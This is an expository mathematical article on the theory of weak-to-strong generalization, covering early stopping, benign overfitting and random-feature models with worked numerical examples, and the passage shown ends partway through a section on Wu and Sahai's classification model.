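# Interpolation, benign overfitting and early stopping in weak-to-strong generalization

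## The setting: fitting weak labels is not the same as copying the teacher

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a model trained only on a weaker model's imperfect labels becomes more accurate than the weaker model. Researchers study it mainly because they expect that people will eventually have to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. In the experiments, the weak model stands in for the human supervisor.

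A limited model, the teacher, first trains on true labels. It then predicts labels for new inputs, and a stronger model, the student, trains only on those predictions, which are usually called weak labels.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model across a range of language tasks. The student typically recovered about half of the performance gap between its teacher and a GPT-4 fine-tuned on true labels. The team remarked that "it is not obvious why this should happen at all".

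The training objective measures only agreement with the teacher, so a student that minimized it perfectly would reproduce the teacher's mistakes. Theorists have since proved that the student can still outperform the teacher, but their results seem to conflict. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai (2025) show that a student can fit every weak label exactly and still beat its teacher. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) study a student that must stop training early, because with unlimited weak labels it would otherwise become a replica of the teacher. The results are compatible because the first student matches its teacher's labels only on a finite training set, which is a much weaker condition than agreeing with the teacher everywhere, as the second student would without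 early stopping.

### Measuring the gain

Write $f^*$ for the target, the function that gives the true answer for each input $x$. The squared error of a predictor $f$ is its average squared distance from the target on fresh inputs:

$$L(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - f^*(x))^2\big].$$

For convenience, we scale the target so that always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Classification error is the share of fresh inputs that a predictor misclassifies. With two equally common classes, random guessing gives an error of 0.5.

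The gain is the teacher's error minus the student's error, with both errors measured against the truth. It is positive when the student wins. Burns and colleagues report a rescaled version, the performance gap recovered (PGR), which divides the gain by the largest gain one could reasonably hope for:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{L_{\text{teacher}} - L_{\text{student}}}{L_{\text{teacher}} - L_{\text{ceiling}}}.$$

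The ceiling is the error of the same strong model when trained on true labels. A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well with weak labels as it would with true ones, and a PGR of 0 means that it does no better than its teacher. Theoretical work often omits the ceiling. Medvedev and colleagues point out that, because the ceiling cannot be below zero, the gain divided by the teacher's error is a lower bound on the PGR. For example, if the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's is 0.01, the gain is 0.09 and the PGR is at least 0.9.

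### What gradient descent finds in a linear model

Most of the theory concerns linear models $f(x) = \theta^\top x$, which multiply each feature of the input by a weight and add up the results. These include neural networks in which only the last layer is trained, since such a network is linear in the features that the earlier layers compute.

Suppose there are $n$ training inputs, stacked as the rows of a matrix $X$, with labels $y$. Training minimizes $\tfrac12\|X\theta - y\|^2$. Gradient descent does this by repeatedly moving the weights $\theta$ a small step along $-X^\top(X\theta - y)$. If the model has more features than training examples, infinitely many weight vectors will usually interpolate the labels, meaning that they satisfy $X\theta = y$ exactly.

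The starting point settles which of them gradient descent reaches. Each step adds some combination of the training inputs to the weights. Weights that start at zero therefore remain a combination of training inputs throughout, and only one interpolator has that form:

$$\hat\theta = X^\top (XX^\top)^{-1} y.$$

Every other interpolator is $\hat\theta + v$ for some nonzero $v$ with $Xv = 0$, which means $v$ is perpendicular to all the training inputs and hence to $\hat\theta$. By Pythagoras, $\|\hat\theta + v\|^2 = \|\hat\theta\|^2 + \|v\|^2$, so $\hat\theta$ is the minimum-norm interpolator. Gradient descent from zero converges to it, a standard fact that *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) gives as the reason so much of the literature studies this interpolator.

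The objective had no term favoring small weights. They result from implicit regularization, a bias toward some predictors that comes from the algorithm, its starting point, its running time or the limited data, without any added penalty. Explicit regularization puts this bias in the objective, as when a ridge penalty adds a multiple of $\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. Burns and colleagues also tried an explicit term, which reinforces the student's confidence in its own predictions even where they contradict the weak labels.

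### Benign and harmful overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a predictor interpolates imperfect labels and still has small test error. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) shows when this happens for the minimum-norm interpolator, contrary to the long-held textbook view that fitting noisy labels perfectly leads to bad predictions. The data need many directions of low variance, significantly more than there are training examples. The interpolator can then absorb the noise by putting a little weight on each of these directions. Because a new input barely varies along any one of them, the absorbed noise has little effect on the prediction.

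Overfitting is harmful when a model fits its training data perfectly but has large test error. In the setting that Bartlett and colleagues study, this happens when the low-variance directions are too few or too uneven. The expected error then stays above the best achievable error by at least a fixed fraction of the noise variance.

This does not carry over directly to weak labels, because Bartlett and colleagues assume label noise that averages to zero at every input, whereas a teacher makes the same mistake every time it labels the same input. If the teacher is linear in the student's features and the student trains on its raw scores, the labels contain no noise and follow a linear rule exactly, but the rule is wrong. The teacher is the best predictor of these labels, so a theorem showing that the student predicts them near-optimally also shows that the student is close to the teacher and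 can improve on it only slightly. A proof of weak-to-strong generalization by benign overfitting must also show that interpolation shrinks the teacher's errors more than it shrinks the signal.

### Copying gives zero gain

Copying means matching the teacher's predictions on the whole input distribution, and it always makes the gain zero. If $\mathbb{E}[(f_{\text{student}}(x) - f_{\text{teacher}}(x))^2] = 0$, the two predictors give the same answer on every input outside a set of probability zero, so $L(f_{\text{student}}) = L(f_{\text{teacher}})$.

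With unlimited weak labels the quantity that training minimizes is exactly this expected squared disagreement. A student that can represent the teacher can bring it down to zero, and only copies of the teacher get there. Complete training on unlimited data therefore wipes out the gain, however strong the student is. Burns and colleagues make the same observation about their own setup: with infinite data, naive fitting should end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. (A student that cannot represent the teacher escapes the argument, since no amount of training turns it into a copy.)

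The triangle inequality gives a quantitative version of this fact. The square roots of the student's and teacher's errors can differ by no more than the root-mean-square distance between their predictions. If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the student's is 0.01, the square roots are about 0.316 and 0.1, so their predictions must differ by at least 0.216 in root mean square. A student must therefore disagree with the teacher to improve on it, but many ways of disagreeing bring no improvement.

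The argument fails on a finite sample, where zero training loss means only that the student and teacher agree on the $n$ training inputs. In a linear model with $d > n$ features, the student's weights can differ from the teacher's by any $v$ with $Xv = 0$ and still fit every label. For inputs in general position, these $v$ form a space of dimension $d - n$. Once there are $d$ weak labels, only $v = 0$ remains, so the teacher is the only linear predictor that fits them all. The threshold is less sharp for hard labels, which record only the teacher's chosen class. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the teacher in that case when the weak labels far outnumber the features.

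### A running example

In a small numerical example, the input has 1,001 independent Gaussian coordinates with mean zero. The first, the signal direction, has variance 1. The other 1,000 are tail directions with variance 0.01 each. The target is the signal coordinate, $f^*(x) = x_0$. A predictor's energy is the average square of its output, so the target has energy 1, all of it on the signal. This spectrum belongs to a family for which Medvedev and colleagues prove a gain.

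The teacher has coefficient 0.9 on the signal and spreads a further energy of 0.09 over the tail, where the target has none. Its error is

$$(1 - 0.9)^2 + 0.09 = 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10.$$

These numbers follow from the teacher's error if the teacher fits the target as well as its limited features allow. Its features are mixtures of the coordinates, so it cannot pick up the signal without also picking up some tail. The best fit is the projection of the target onto the functions the teacher can express, and the residual is uncorrelated with that projection, so $\mathbb{E}[f_{\text{teacher}} f^*] = \mathbb{E}[f_{\text{teacher}}^2]$. In the example, the left side is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$ and the right side is $0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90$. More generally, a best-fitting teacher with signal coefficient $a$ must have tail energy $a - a^2$, which makes its error $1 - a$. An error of 0.10 therefore implies a signal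 coefficient of 0.9 and a tail energy of 0.09.

The student uses all 1,001 coordinates, so it can represent both the teacher and the target exactly. If it kept the teacher's coefficient of 0.9 on the signal and dropped the tail, its error would be 0.01.

Now suppose this student gets a single weak label, for an input of typical size with signal coordinate 1 and every tail coordinate equal to 0.1 or −0.1. If the teacher's tail adds 0.3, or one standard deviation, to its answer, the weak label is 1.2. Many linear predictors fit this label exactly, including the teacher, the minimum-norm interpolator, and a predictor that has coefficient 1 on the signal and makes up the missing 0.2 with tiny tail weights.

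| Predictor | Signal coefficient | Squared norm of weights | Squared error | Gain | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.9 | 9.81 | 0.10 | 0 | 10.2% |
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.109 | 0.131 | 0.795 | −0.695 | 9.7% |
| Signal plus tiny tail weights | 1 | 1.004 | 0.00004 | just under 0.10 | 0.2% |

All three have zero training loss. Gradient descent from zero converges to the one in the middle row. That solution differs from the teacher, and its squared error is much larger because one label is too little data to bring the signal coefficient close to 1.

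The last column gives classification error, which the literature mixes with squared error. It treats the sign of $x_0$ as the true class and uses the arctangent formula that Wu and Sahai use for Gaussian data. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor never changes the sign of a prediction, so classification error is unaffected by the shrinkage that ruins the middle row's squared error. The one-label student even has a slightly lower classification error than its teacher, but only because the chosen input happened to have a large enough signal coordinate. If that coordinate had been near zero, the student would have been close to random guessing. A proof that the student improves on its teacher under one kind of error need not imply that it improves under the other.

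### Three ways for training to end

Early stopping means ending training before the training loss has converged. Gradient descent learns each direction at a speed proportional to that direction's variance, so in the example it learns the signal 100 times as fast as the tail. If training stops at the right time, the student learns most of the teacher's signal but avoids most of its tail error.

Training can also run to convergence on a finite set of weak labels. With fewer than 1,001 labels, the result is the minimum-norm interpolator. Whether it beats the teacher depends on the number of labels, which error one measures, and how the variance is spread over the tail.

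Training can instead run to convergence on unlimited data. The student then matches the teacher's 0.9 on the signal, 0.09 in the tail and error of 0.10.

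## Early stopping: gains that exist only before the student copies the teacher

In the model of Medvedev and colleagues, the student and the teacher differ only in size. The student's error falls far below the teacher's before further training makes it copy the teacher, even though the student has no pretraining or better-chosen features.

### Two networks with random features

Both models are two-layer networks that compute

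$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} w_i\,\sigma(\langle u_i, x\rangle).$$

Each of the $M$ units applies a fixed function $\sigma$ to a weighted sum of the input coordinates, with random weights $u_i$. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_i$, so the network is a linear model on $M$ random features.

Medvedev and colleagues analyze two versions. The first uses the ReLU function $\sigma(z) = \max(z, 0)$, with inputs and vectors $u_i$ distributed uniformly over a sphere. The second uses $\sigma(z) = z$, so each feature is a weighted sum of the input coordinates with random weights. The coordinates are Gaussian with unequal variances. A linear network with fewer units than coordinates can express only some of the linear functions of its input, which is why a narrow teacher is weak.

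The teacher trains on true labels with so much data that it reaches the lowest error its features allow. Its remaining error therefore comes entirely from having too few features, not from noisy labels or a small sample.

The student has many more units than the teacher, with its own random vectors, and its output weights start at zero. Each training step uses a fresh input that the teacher has labeled. As the steps get smaller, the student's path approaches gradient flow (the continuous-time version of gradient descent) on the expected squared disagreement with the teacher. The proofs assume an infinitely wide student, and the results extend to finite students that are wide enough.

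### The student at time t

Changing the output weights along the gradient changes the student's function $f_t$ at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[K(x,x')\,(f_{\text{teacher}}(x') - f_t(x'))\big], \qquad K(x,x') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle)\,\sigma(\langle u,x'\rangle)\big],$$

with time measured in units that absorb a constant factor. The kernel $K$ describes how strongly a correction at one input $x'$ changes the prediction at another input $x$.

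The kernel's eigenfunctions $e_1, e_2, \dots$ have mean square 1 and are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two averages to zero. Its eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$ give the variance of the student's features along each of these directions. In the linear version with independent coordinates, the eigenfunctions are the rescaled coordinates, and the eigenvalues are the variances of the original coordinates.

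Let $a_i$ be the teacher's coefficient on $e_i$ and $c_i(t)$ the student's. The kernel multiplies the disagreement along $e_i$ by $\lambda_i$, so the equation splits into one independent equation per direction:

$$\frac{dc_i}{dt} = \lambda_i\,(a_i - c_i), \qquad c_i(0) = 0.$$

The difference $a_i - c_i$ starts at $a_i$ and decays at rate $\lambda_i$, which gives

$$c_i(t) = \big(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\big)\,a_i.$$

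The student at time $t$ is thus the teacher's function with each component multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1. For component $i$, this factor is about 0.63 at time $1/\lambda_i$. Much earlier it is roughly $\lambda_i t$, which is close to 0, and much later it is close to 1. The student therefore learns the high-variance directions, where $\lambda_i$ is large, first.

This filter acts on the teacher's correct components and mistakes alike, so it helps only if the correct components lie mostly in high-variance directions and the mistakes mostly in low-variance ones.

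A ridge penalty also shrinks low-variance directions the most. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) prove that gradient flow stopped at time $t$ has at most 1.69 times the risk of ridge regression with penalty $1/t$. Early stopping is therefore a form of implicit regularization closely related to ridge regression.

### The running example under early stopping

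In the running example the eigenvalues are 1 for the signal and 0.01 for each tail direction. Applying the filter to the teacher gives the student's error at time $t$:

$$L(t) = \big(1 - 0.9\,(1 - e^{-t})\big)^2 + 0.09\,\big(1 - e^{-0.01t}\big)^2.$$

The first term is the missing signal, and the second is the tail error that the student has picked up from the teacher.

| Training time | Signal coefficient | Tail energy | Squared error | Gain | Classification error |
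|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.569 | 0.00001 | 0.186 | −0.086 | 0.2% |
| 7.5 | 0.8995 | 0.0005 | 0.0106 | 0.089 | 0.8% |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 0.046 | 0.054 | 6.6% |
| No stopping | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0 | 10.2% |

At $t = 1$ the student has learned too little of the signal and does worse than its teacher. It overtakes the teacher at about $t = 1.4$ and reaches its lowest error, about 0.0106, shortly before $t = 7.5$. By then it has learned almost all of the teacher's signal, so only the teacher's tail error is left to learn. By $t = 100$ the student has lost about 40 percent of its best gain.

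The training loss does not show the student's increasing error. Between $t = 7.5$ and $t = 100$, the student's squared disagreement with the teacher falls from 0.077 to 0.012, while its error against the truth more than quadruples.

Unlike squared error, classification error depends only on the ratio of tail to signal in the student's output, and that ratio grows throughout training. Stopping right after the start therefore gives the lowest classification error, about 0.1 percent. But this is a poor stopping time for squared error, which is still close to 1 because the student's outputs are close to zero.

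### Why the teacher's mistakes lie mostly in the tail

In the running example, an average random feature has signal energy 1 and tail energy $1{,}000 \times 0.01 = 10$, so most of any single feature's energy is in the tail.

The teacher can do better by combining its features, weighting each one by how much signal it contains. The signal parts then add up while the tail parts partly cancel. With $M$ features, the ratio of tail energy to signal energy is about $10/M$, so adding features reduces the tail but does not remove it when $M$ is much below 1,000.

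Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, give a formula that turns width into error. First solve

$$\sum_i \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \nu} = M$$

for $\nu$. The teacher's error is then the target's energy along each direction times $\nu/(\lambda_i + \nu)$, added up over the directions. An error of 0.10 on a target that lies wholly on the signal needs $\nu = 1/9$, and the sum then comes to about 83. The teacher of the running example is therefore a typical linear network with about 83 random features.

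With a single signal direction, the best-fit property implies that a teacher with error $\varepsilon$ has signal coefficient $1 - \varepsilon$. Its error on the signal is therefore $\varepsilon^2$, and the remaining $\varepsilon - \varepsilon^2$ lies in the tail. The tail accounts for 90 percent of the error when $\varepsilon = 0.10$ and 99 percent when $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A student that removed the whole tail would have error $\varepsilon^2$, which explains the exponent 2 in the theorems.

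### A bound for any spectrum

The same reasoning works for any target that lies in the first $K$ eigendirections, here called the head. Let the target have energy 1 and coefficients $b_i$. Split the teacher's error $L_{\text{TE}}$ into a part $H$ in the head and a part $R$ in the tail. In a head direction the student's deviation from the truth is

$$c_i(t) - b_i = \big(1 - e^{-\lambda_i t}\big)(a_i - b_i) - e^{-\lambda_i t}\,b_i.$$

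The first term is the teacher's own mistake, slightly shrunk, and the second is signal that the student has yet to learn. In the tail, the filter factor is at most $\lambda_{K+1} t$. Adding these up gives a bound on the student's error:

$$L_{\text{ST}}(t) \le \big(\sqrt{H} + e^{-\lambda_K t}\big)^2 + (\lambda_{K+1}\,t)^2\,R.$$

For the running example at $t = 7.5$ the right side is 0.0106, almost exactly the true value. Stopping at $t = \log(1/L_{\text{TE}})/\lambda_K$ brings the unlearned signal down to the size of the teacher's error, and dividing by that error gives a multiplicative bound:

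$$\frac{L_{\text{ST}}}{L_{\text{TE}}} \le \left(\sqrt{\frac{H}{L_{\text{TE}}}} + \sqrt{L_{\text{TE}}}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\lambda_{K+1}}{\lambda_K}\,\log\frac{1}{L_{\text{TE}}}\right)^2.$$

The general theorem of Medvedev and colleagues also bounds the student's error by a multiple of the teacher's, and it depends on the same two properties of the problem.

The gain from early stopping depends partly on the eigenvalue gap, the drop from $\lambda_K$ to $\lambda_{K+1}$. A large gap lets the student finish learning the signal before it learns much of the tail. If all directions had the same eigenvalue, there would be no gap, and the student would always be a scaled-down copy of the teacher. Scaling the example's teacher by a factor $s$ gives an error of $1 - 1.8s + 0.9s^2$, which is lowest at $s = 1$, so no stopping time would produce a gain.

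The other is the alignment between the teacher's features and the student's leading eigendirections. With good alignment, the teacher can represent the head well, so $H$ is a small share of the teacher's error. Early stopping cannot repair mistakes in the head, because the student learns them together with the signal.

*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) proves a related result for high-dimensional linear regression, where a student that trains for fewer steps can filter out the teacher's tail noise and reach lower risk than the teacher.

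### What the theorems establish

For linear features, Medvedev and colleagues prove a quadratic improvement. The input has $k$ signal directions of variance 1 and $d - k$ tail directions of variance $(d-k)^{-2/3}$, the target is a linear function of the signal directions, and $d$ must exceed $k$ by at least a constant times $k^3$. The teacher has $M_{\text{TE}} = (d-k)^{2/3}$ units, and the student stops at a time proportional to $\log M_{\text{TE}}$. With probability at least 0.99,

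$$L_{\text{ST}} \le \tilde{O}\big(k\,L_{\text{TE}}^2\big),$$

where the tilde hides logarithmic factors. With $k = 1$ and $d = 1{,}001$ the tail variance is 0.01, as in the running example. The theorem's teacher would then have 100 units, slightly more than the 83 or so behind an error of 0.10.

Part of the result for ReLU features holds unconditionally, while a sharper part rests on an unproven assumption. The target is an even polynomial of degree at most $k$, possibly with a linear function added, because the student cannot learn components of odd degree three or higher. The eigenfunctions of the ReLU kernel on the sphere are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials sorted by degree, and the eigenvalues for those odd degrees are zero. The eigenvalues for the remaining degrees fall by roughly a factor of $d$ per degree, so the student learns low-degree components first.

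If the teacher has at least on the order of $d^{2k}$ units and the student stops at a suitable time of order $\log M_{\text{TE}}$, then with probability at least $1 - 3/M_{\text{TE}}$

$$L_{\text{ST}} \le C\,\frac{\log^2 M_{\text{TE}} + \log^2 L_{\text{TE}}}{\sqrt{M_{\text{TE}}}}\,L_{\text{TE}},$$

where $C$ depends on $d$ and $k$. As the teacher gets wider, the ratio of the student's error to the teacher's goes to zero and the PGR goes to 1. Medvedev and colleagues point out that the PGR is too coarse to show how fast this happens. A student that removes 99 percent of its teacher's error has a PGR of at least 0.99 whether the teacher's error was 0.1 or 0.0001.

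An exponent requires a lower limit on the teacher's error at a given width. For this the team relies on Gaussian universality, the assumption that the expected error stays the same if one replaces the eigenfunctions with Gaussian variables of matching variance. For $d > 200$, the teacher's error is then at least of order $M_{\text{TE}}^{-1.02}$. It follows that $1/\sqrt{M_{\text{TE}}}$ is at most of order $L_{\text{TE}}^{0.49}$, and the bound becomes

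$$L_{\text{ST}} = \tilde{O}\big(L_{\text{TE}}^{1.49}\big).$$

Larger dimensions bring the exponent close to 1.5. The team expected the true exponent to be higher, but proved that it cannot exceed 2 in these models.

Oliveira and Paquette raise the ReLU exponent to 2 when the target is a single spherical harmonic, so the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. They let the dimension $d$ grow and give the teacher $d^{\alpha}$ units, with $\alpha$ larger than the target's degree. For example, with a degree-two target and $d^3$ units, the teacher's error shrinks like $1/d$ and the student's like $1/d^2$.

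This result also depends on Gaussian universality. Oliveira and Paquette prove their theorems for explicit formulas that replace the random errors, and they assume that the ReLU networks follow these formulas. Their simulations at dimensions 8, 16 and 28 agree closely with the formulas, which supports the assumption but does not prove it.

The exponent can drop when a target mixes several degrees. Oliveira and Paquette add a very small degree-four component to a degree-two target and give the teacher $d^5$ units, enough to learn both. Each component alone would allow a quadratic improvement. In the mixture, however, the student takes so long to learn the small component that it also copies the teacher's degree-four mistakes about the large one, and the exponent is only 5/3 even at the best stopping time.

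Early stopping fails more seriously when the teacher is too narrow to learn one of the target's components. If the teacher has $d^3$ units and the target has a degree-four component with energy proportional to $1/d$, the teacher misses almost all of that component. Its labels then contain almost none of it, and no stopping time lets the student improve on the teacher by more than a constant factor.

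### What the simulations show

Medvedev and colleagues simulated ReLU networks with 32 input dimensions, a linear target, a student of 16,384 units and teachers of 16 to 256 units. They recorded each student's lowest error over the whole training run and fitted a power law to the results:

$$L_{\text{ST}} = 1.18\,L_{\text{TE}}^{1.85}.$$

On this curve, a teacher with an error of 0.10 would produce a student with an error of 0.017. The fitted exponent is between the proven 1.49 and the later result of 2 for very high dimensions.

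A separate simulation used linear features, one signal direction, an infinitely wide student and teachers of 128 to 4,096 units. The fit was

$$L_{\text{ST}} = 1.12\,L_{\text{TE}}^{2.03}.$$

At a teacher error of 0.10, this curve gives 0.0105, close to the running example's 0.0106. The fitted exponent is consistent with the limit of 2, since a fit over a limited range of widths can come out slightly above it.

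These experiments support the mechanism, but the ReLU simulations do not test the theorem at the widths where it applies to more complex targets. For a quadratic target in 32 dimensions, $d^{2k}$ is about a million units, and the widest ReLU teacher had 256. The fits also use the best stopping time for each teacher, which one can find only by measuring the student against the truth. Someone with only weak labels would have to choose the stopping time another way, and could expect at most the gain the fitted curves show.

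When the team kept training the ReLU students, the gain shrank. At convergence each student reproduced its teacher, so it had the same error. Oliveira and Paquette find the same limit in their formulas, and they also show which earlier stopping times preserve all, part or none of the quadratic improvement.

### What makes stopping essential

The student inevitably copies the teacher here because the weak labels are unlimited and the student can represent the teacher. Its gains before that point depend instead on starting from zero.

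If the student in the running example could use only the signal coordinate, it would converge to an error of 0.01 and keep its gain however long it trained. Many earlier proofs of weak-to-strong generalization restrict the student in a similar way. Medvedev and colleagues object that such a student may not be stronger than its teacher and may just have a different bias. Their student can express everything the teacher can, so only early stopping keeps it from copying the teacher.

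A different starting point would not prevent copying either. If the student starts with coefficients $g_i$, the solution becomes

$$c_i(t) = a_i + e^{-\lambda_i t}(g_i - a_i),$$

which still converges to the teacher. What changes is the student's error along the way. Suppose the student in the example starts with random tail weights of total energy 1, unrelated to the teacher's. At $t = 7.5$ most of that energy is still there and the error is about 0.87. The best time to stop is now around $t = 250$, and the error is then about 0.093, so almost nothing remains of the gain. A student that starts as a copy of the teacher has no gain at any time.

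Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, attribute the need for early stopping in the random-feature model to training on the whole distribution of weak labels rather than a finite sample. In their own finite-sample setting, early stopping can produce a gain but is not strictly required. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use neither early stopping nor penalties. In their linear model, a fully trained student beats its teacher exactly when the number of weak labels is in an intermediate range. With fewer labels the student learns too little of the signal, and with more it inherits the teacher's noise.

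## Benign overfitting: students that fit every weak label and still beat the teacher

A student that trains to convergence on a finite set of weak labels reproduces all of the teacher's mistakes on that set. It can still beat the teacher if fitting those mistakes barely changes its predictions on new inputs.

### Absorbing noise in many small directions

Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove this for a simple example. The correct answer $y$ is a standard Gaussian variable, and the teacher observes it only through a noisy feature

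$$h = \sqrt{\eta}\,y + \sqrt{1-\eta}\,\zeta,$$

where $\zeta$ is independent standard Gaussian noise and $\eta$, between 0 and 1, is the signal's share of the feature's variance. The student has a feature equal to $y$ itself. Each model also has $d-1$ features of pure noise, independent of everything else, with a total variance of $\sigma^2$.

The teacher trains on true labels. With enough of them, its coefficient on $h$ approaches $\mathbb{E}[hy]/\mathbb{E}[h^2] = \sqrt{\eta}$, and its predictions become

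$$f_{\text{teacher}} = \sqrt{\eta}\,h = \eta\,y + \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta.$$

Like the teacher in the running example, it fits the target as well as its features allow, so its error is one minus its signal coefficient, or $1-\eta$. Missing signal contributes $(1-\eta)^2$ of this error, and noise contributes $\eta(1-\eta)$.

The student then fits $n$ weak labels from this teacher. On each training input, the student's noise features form a vector $\xi_i$ whose squared length is about $\sigma^2$. Xue and colleagues assume that $d$ is much larger than $n^2$, which makes these vectors almost perpendicular to each other. The student can therefore adjust its answer on one training input while barely changing its answers on the others.

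Let $\mathbf{y}$ hold the correct answers on the training inputs and $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ the weak labels. The matrix $XX^\top$ in the formula for the minimum-norm interpolator is then close to $\mathbf{y}\mathbf{y}^\top + \sigma^2 I$, and the student's coefficient on its signal feature is

$$c \approx \frac{\mathbf{y}^\top\hat{\mathbf{y}}}{\|\mathbf{y}\|^2 + \sigma^2} \approx \frac{\eta\,n}{n + \sigma^2}.$$

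When $\sigma^2$ is small compared with $n$, as the example requires, this is close to $\eta$. The student has learned the teacher's signal coefficient, and each weak label still differs from $c\,y_i$ by a residual $r_i$ of about $\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\zeta_i$.

The noise features absorb these residuals. Adding $r_i\,\xi_i/\sigma^2$ to their weights changes the answer on training input $i$ by $r_i$, as required. On a new input with noise features $\xi$, the same weights contribute $r_i\,(\xi_i\cdot\xi)/\sigma^2$, which has a mean square of only about $r_i^2/d$. All $n$ residuals together add about $\eta(1-\eta)\,n/d$ to the test error, which is negligible. Only the missing signal remains:

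$$L_{\text{student}} \approx (1-\eta)^2.$$

With $\eta = 0.6$, the error falls from 0.4 for the teacher to 0.16 for the student, while the student's training loss is close to zero. The same student would have almost no error if it trained on true labels, so the PGR is about $\eta$.

With $\eta = 0.9$, the teacher has the same error as in the running example, 0.01 from missing signal and 0.09 from noise. A student with 1,000 weak labels, ten million features and $\sigma^2 = 10$ has a signal coefficient of about 0.891 and an error of about 0.012. The absorbed noise accounts for only 0.00001 of that error.

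The formula for $c$ is also the formula for ridge regression on the signal feature alone, with penalty $\sigma^2$, so the noise features implicitly regularize the student even though it interpolates. Too much regularization removes the gain. If $\sigma^2$ were 1,000 in the numerical example, the signal coefficient would fall to 0.45 and the error would rise to 0.30, three times the teacher's.

### Interpolation is harmless here, but it does not cause the gain

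The student in this example could not represent the teacher's noise even with unlimited data, because $\zeta$ is independent of all the student's features. The best prediction of a weak label from those features is $\eta\,y$, which has error $(1-\eta)^2$. A student with unlimited weak labels would reach the same error, and so would a student that had only the signal feature and could not interpolate. Wu and Sahai remark that weak-to-strong generalization is intuitively much simpler when the student cannot represent the noise in the weak labels.

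With a small change to the example, the student beats the teacher only because the sample is finite. Suppose that $\zeta$ is one of the student's own noise features, rescaled to variance 1. The student can now represent the teacher exactly, so with unlimited weak labels it would become a copy of the teacher. But with $n$ labels, it learns only a fraction $n/(n+d)$ of the teacher's coefficient on $\zeta$. In the numerical example this fraction is 0.01 percent, and the student's error is still about 0.012.

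The general theorem of Xue and colleagues covers both versions. It splits each model's features into a principal part, which the training sample represents accurately, and a remainder. Let $P_{\text{w}}$ be the projection onto the predictions that the teacher's principal features can produce on the student's training inputs, slightly shrunk by regularization, and let $P_{\text{s}}$ be the corresponding projection for the student. The teacher's error on these inputs is $(I - P_{\text{w}})\mathbf{y}$, where $\mathbf{y}$ is the vector of true labels. The student's predictions on new inputs inherit only the part of this error that its own principal features can express, $P_{\text{s}}(I - P_{\text{w}})\mathbf{y}$.

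In the example, the teacher's mistake is

$$(I - P_{\text{w}})\mathbf{y} \approx (1-\eta)\,\mathbf{y} - \sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}\,\boldsymbol{\zeta}.$$

The student's principal part is the feature $y$. Projecting the weak labels onto it keeps $(1-\eta)\,\mathbf{y}$ and removes almost all of the noise, since $\mathbf{y}$ and $\boldsymbol{\zeta}$ are nearly perpendicular.

For benign overfitting, the theorem requires that the student's remainder look nearly the same in every direction on the training sample, so that the student can fit any labels, and that any ridge penalty be much smaller than the remainder's own regularizing effect. The student must also be able to reach an error near zero with true labels. Finally, the inherited mistake must be smaller than the teacher's error by a fixed amount $\Delta$:

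$$\frac{1}{n}\,\big\|P_{\text{s}}(I - P_{\text{w}})\,\mathbf{y}\big\|^2 = L_{\text{teacher}} - \Delta.$$

The student's training loss then goes to zero, and its test error is at most $L_{\text{teacher}} - \Delta$ plus a vanishing term.

### Wu and Sahai's model

Wu and Sahai study classification with a student that can represent its teacher exactly. The number of true labels, $n$, sets the scale of the whole problem, and three exponents $p$, $q$ and $r$ describe a model's features:

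| Quantity | Size |
|---|---|
| Number of features | $d = n^p$ |
| Number of favored (high-variance) directions | $s = n^r$ |
| Favored directions' share of the total variance | $a = n^{-q}$ |
| Variance of each favored direction | $\lambda_F = ad/s = n^{p-q-r}$ |
| Variance of each other direction | about 1 |

This is the bi-level ensemble, named for its two levels of variance. It requires $p > 1$, so the features outnumber the true labels; $0 \le r < 1$, so there are fewer favored directions than true labels; and $0 < q < p - r$, so each favored direction has more variance than any unfavored one.

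The features are Gaussian, and the true class is the sign of the input's coordinate along one favored direction. The student has exponents $(p, q, r)$ and the teacher has exponents $(p_{\text{w}}, q_{\text{w}}, r_{\text{w}})$. In the subset ensemble, the teacher's favored features are a rescaled subset of the student's favored features, and its other features are a rescaled subset of the student's other features. The teacher's features include the direction that determines the true class, but that direction typically stands out less than among the student's features.

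Training has three steps:

1. The teacher fits $n$ true labels, coded as 1 and −1, with the minimum-norm interpolator.
2. It labels $m = n^u$ new inputs, with $u > 1$, by the sign of its score.
3. The student fits these hard labels with the minimum-norm interpolator.

Training the student on the teacher's raw scores instead would change only constants in the analysis.

### Survival and contamination

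The student's score on a new input is a weighted sum of Gaussian features. One can always write it as

$$\text{score} = \text{SU}\cdot x_* + \text{CN}\cdot g,$$

where $x_*$ is the signal coordinate that determines the true class, scaled to variance 1, and $g$ is an independent standard Gaussian variable. The survival, SU, is the amount of true signal left in the score after training. The contamination, CN, is the amount of everything else.

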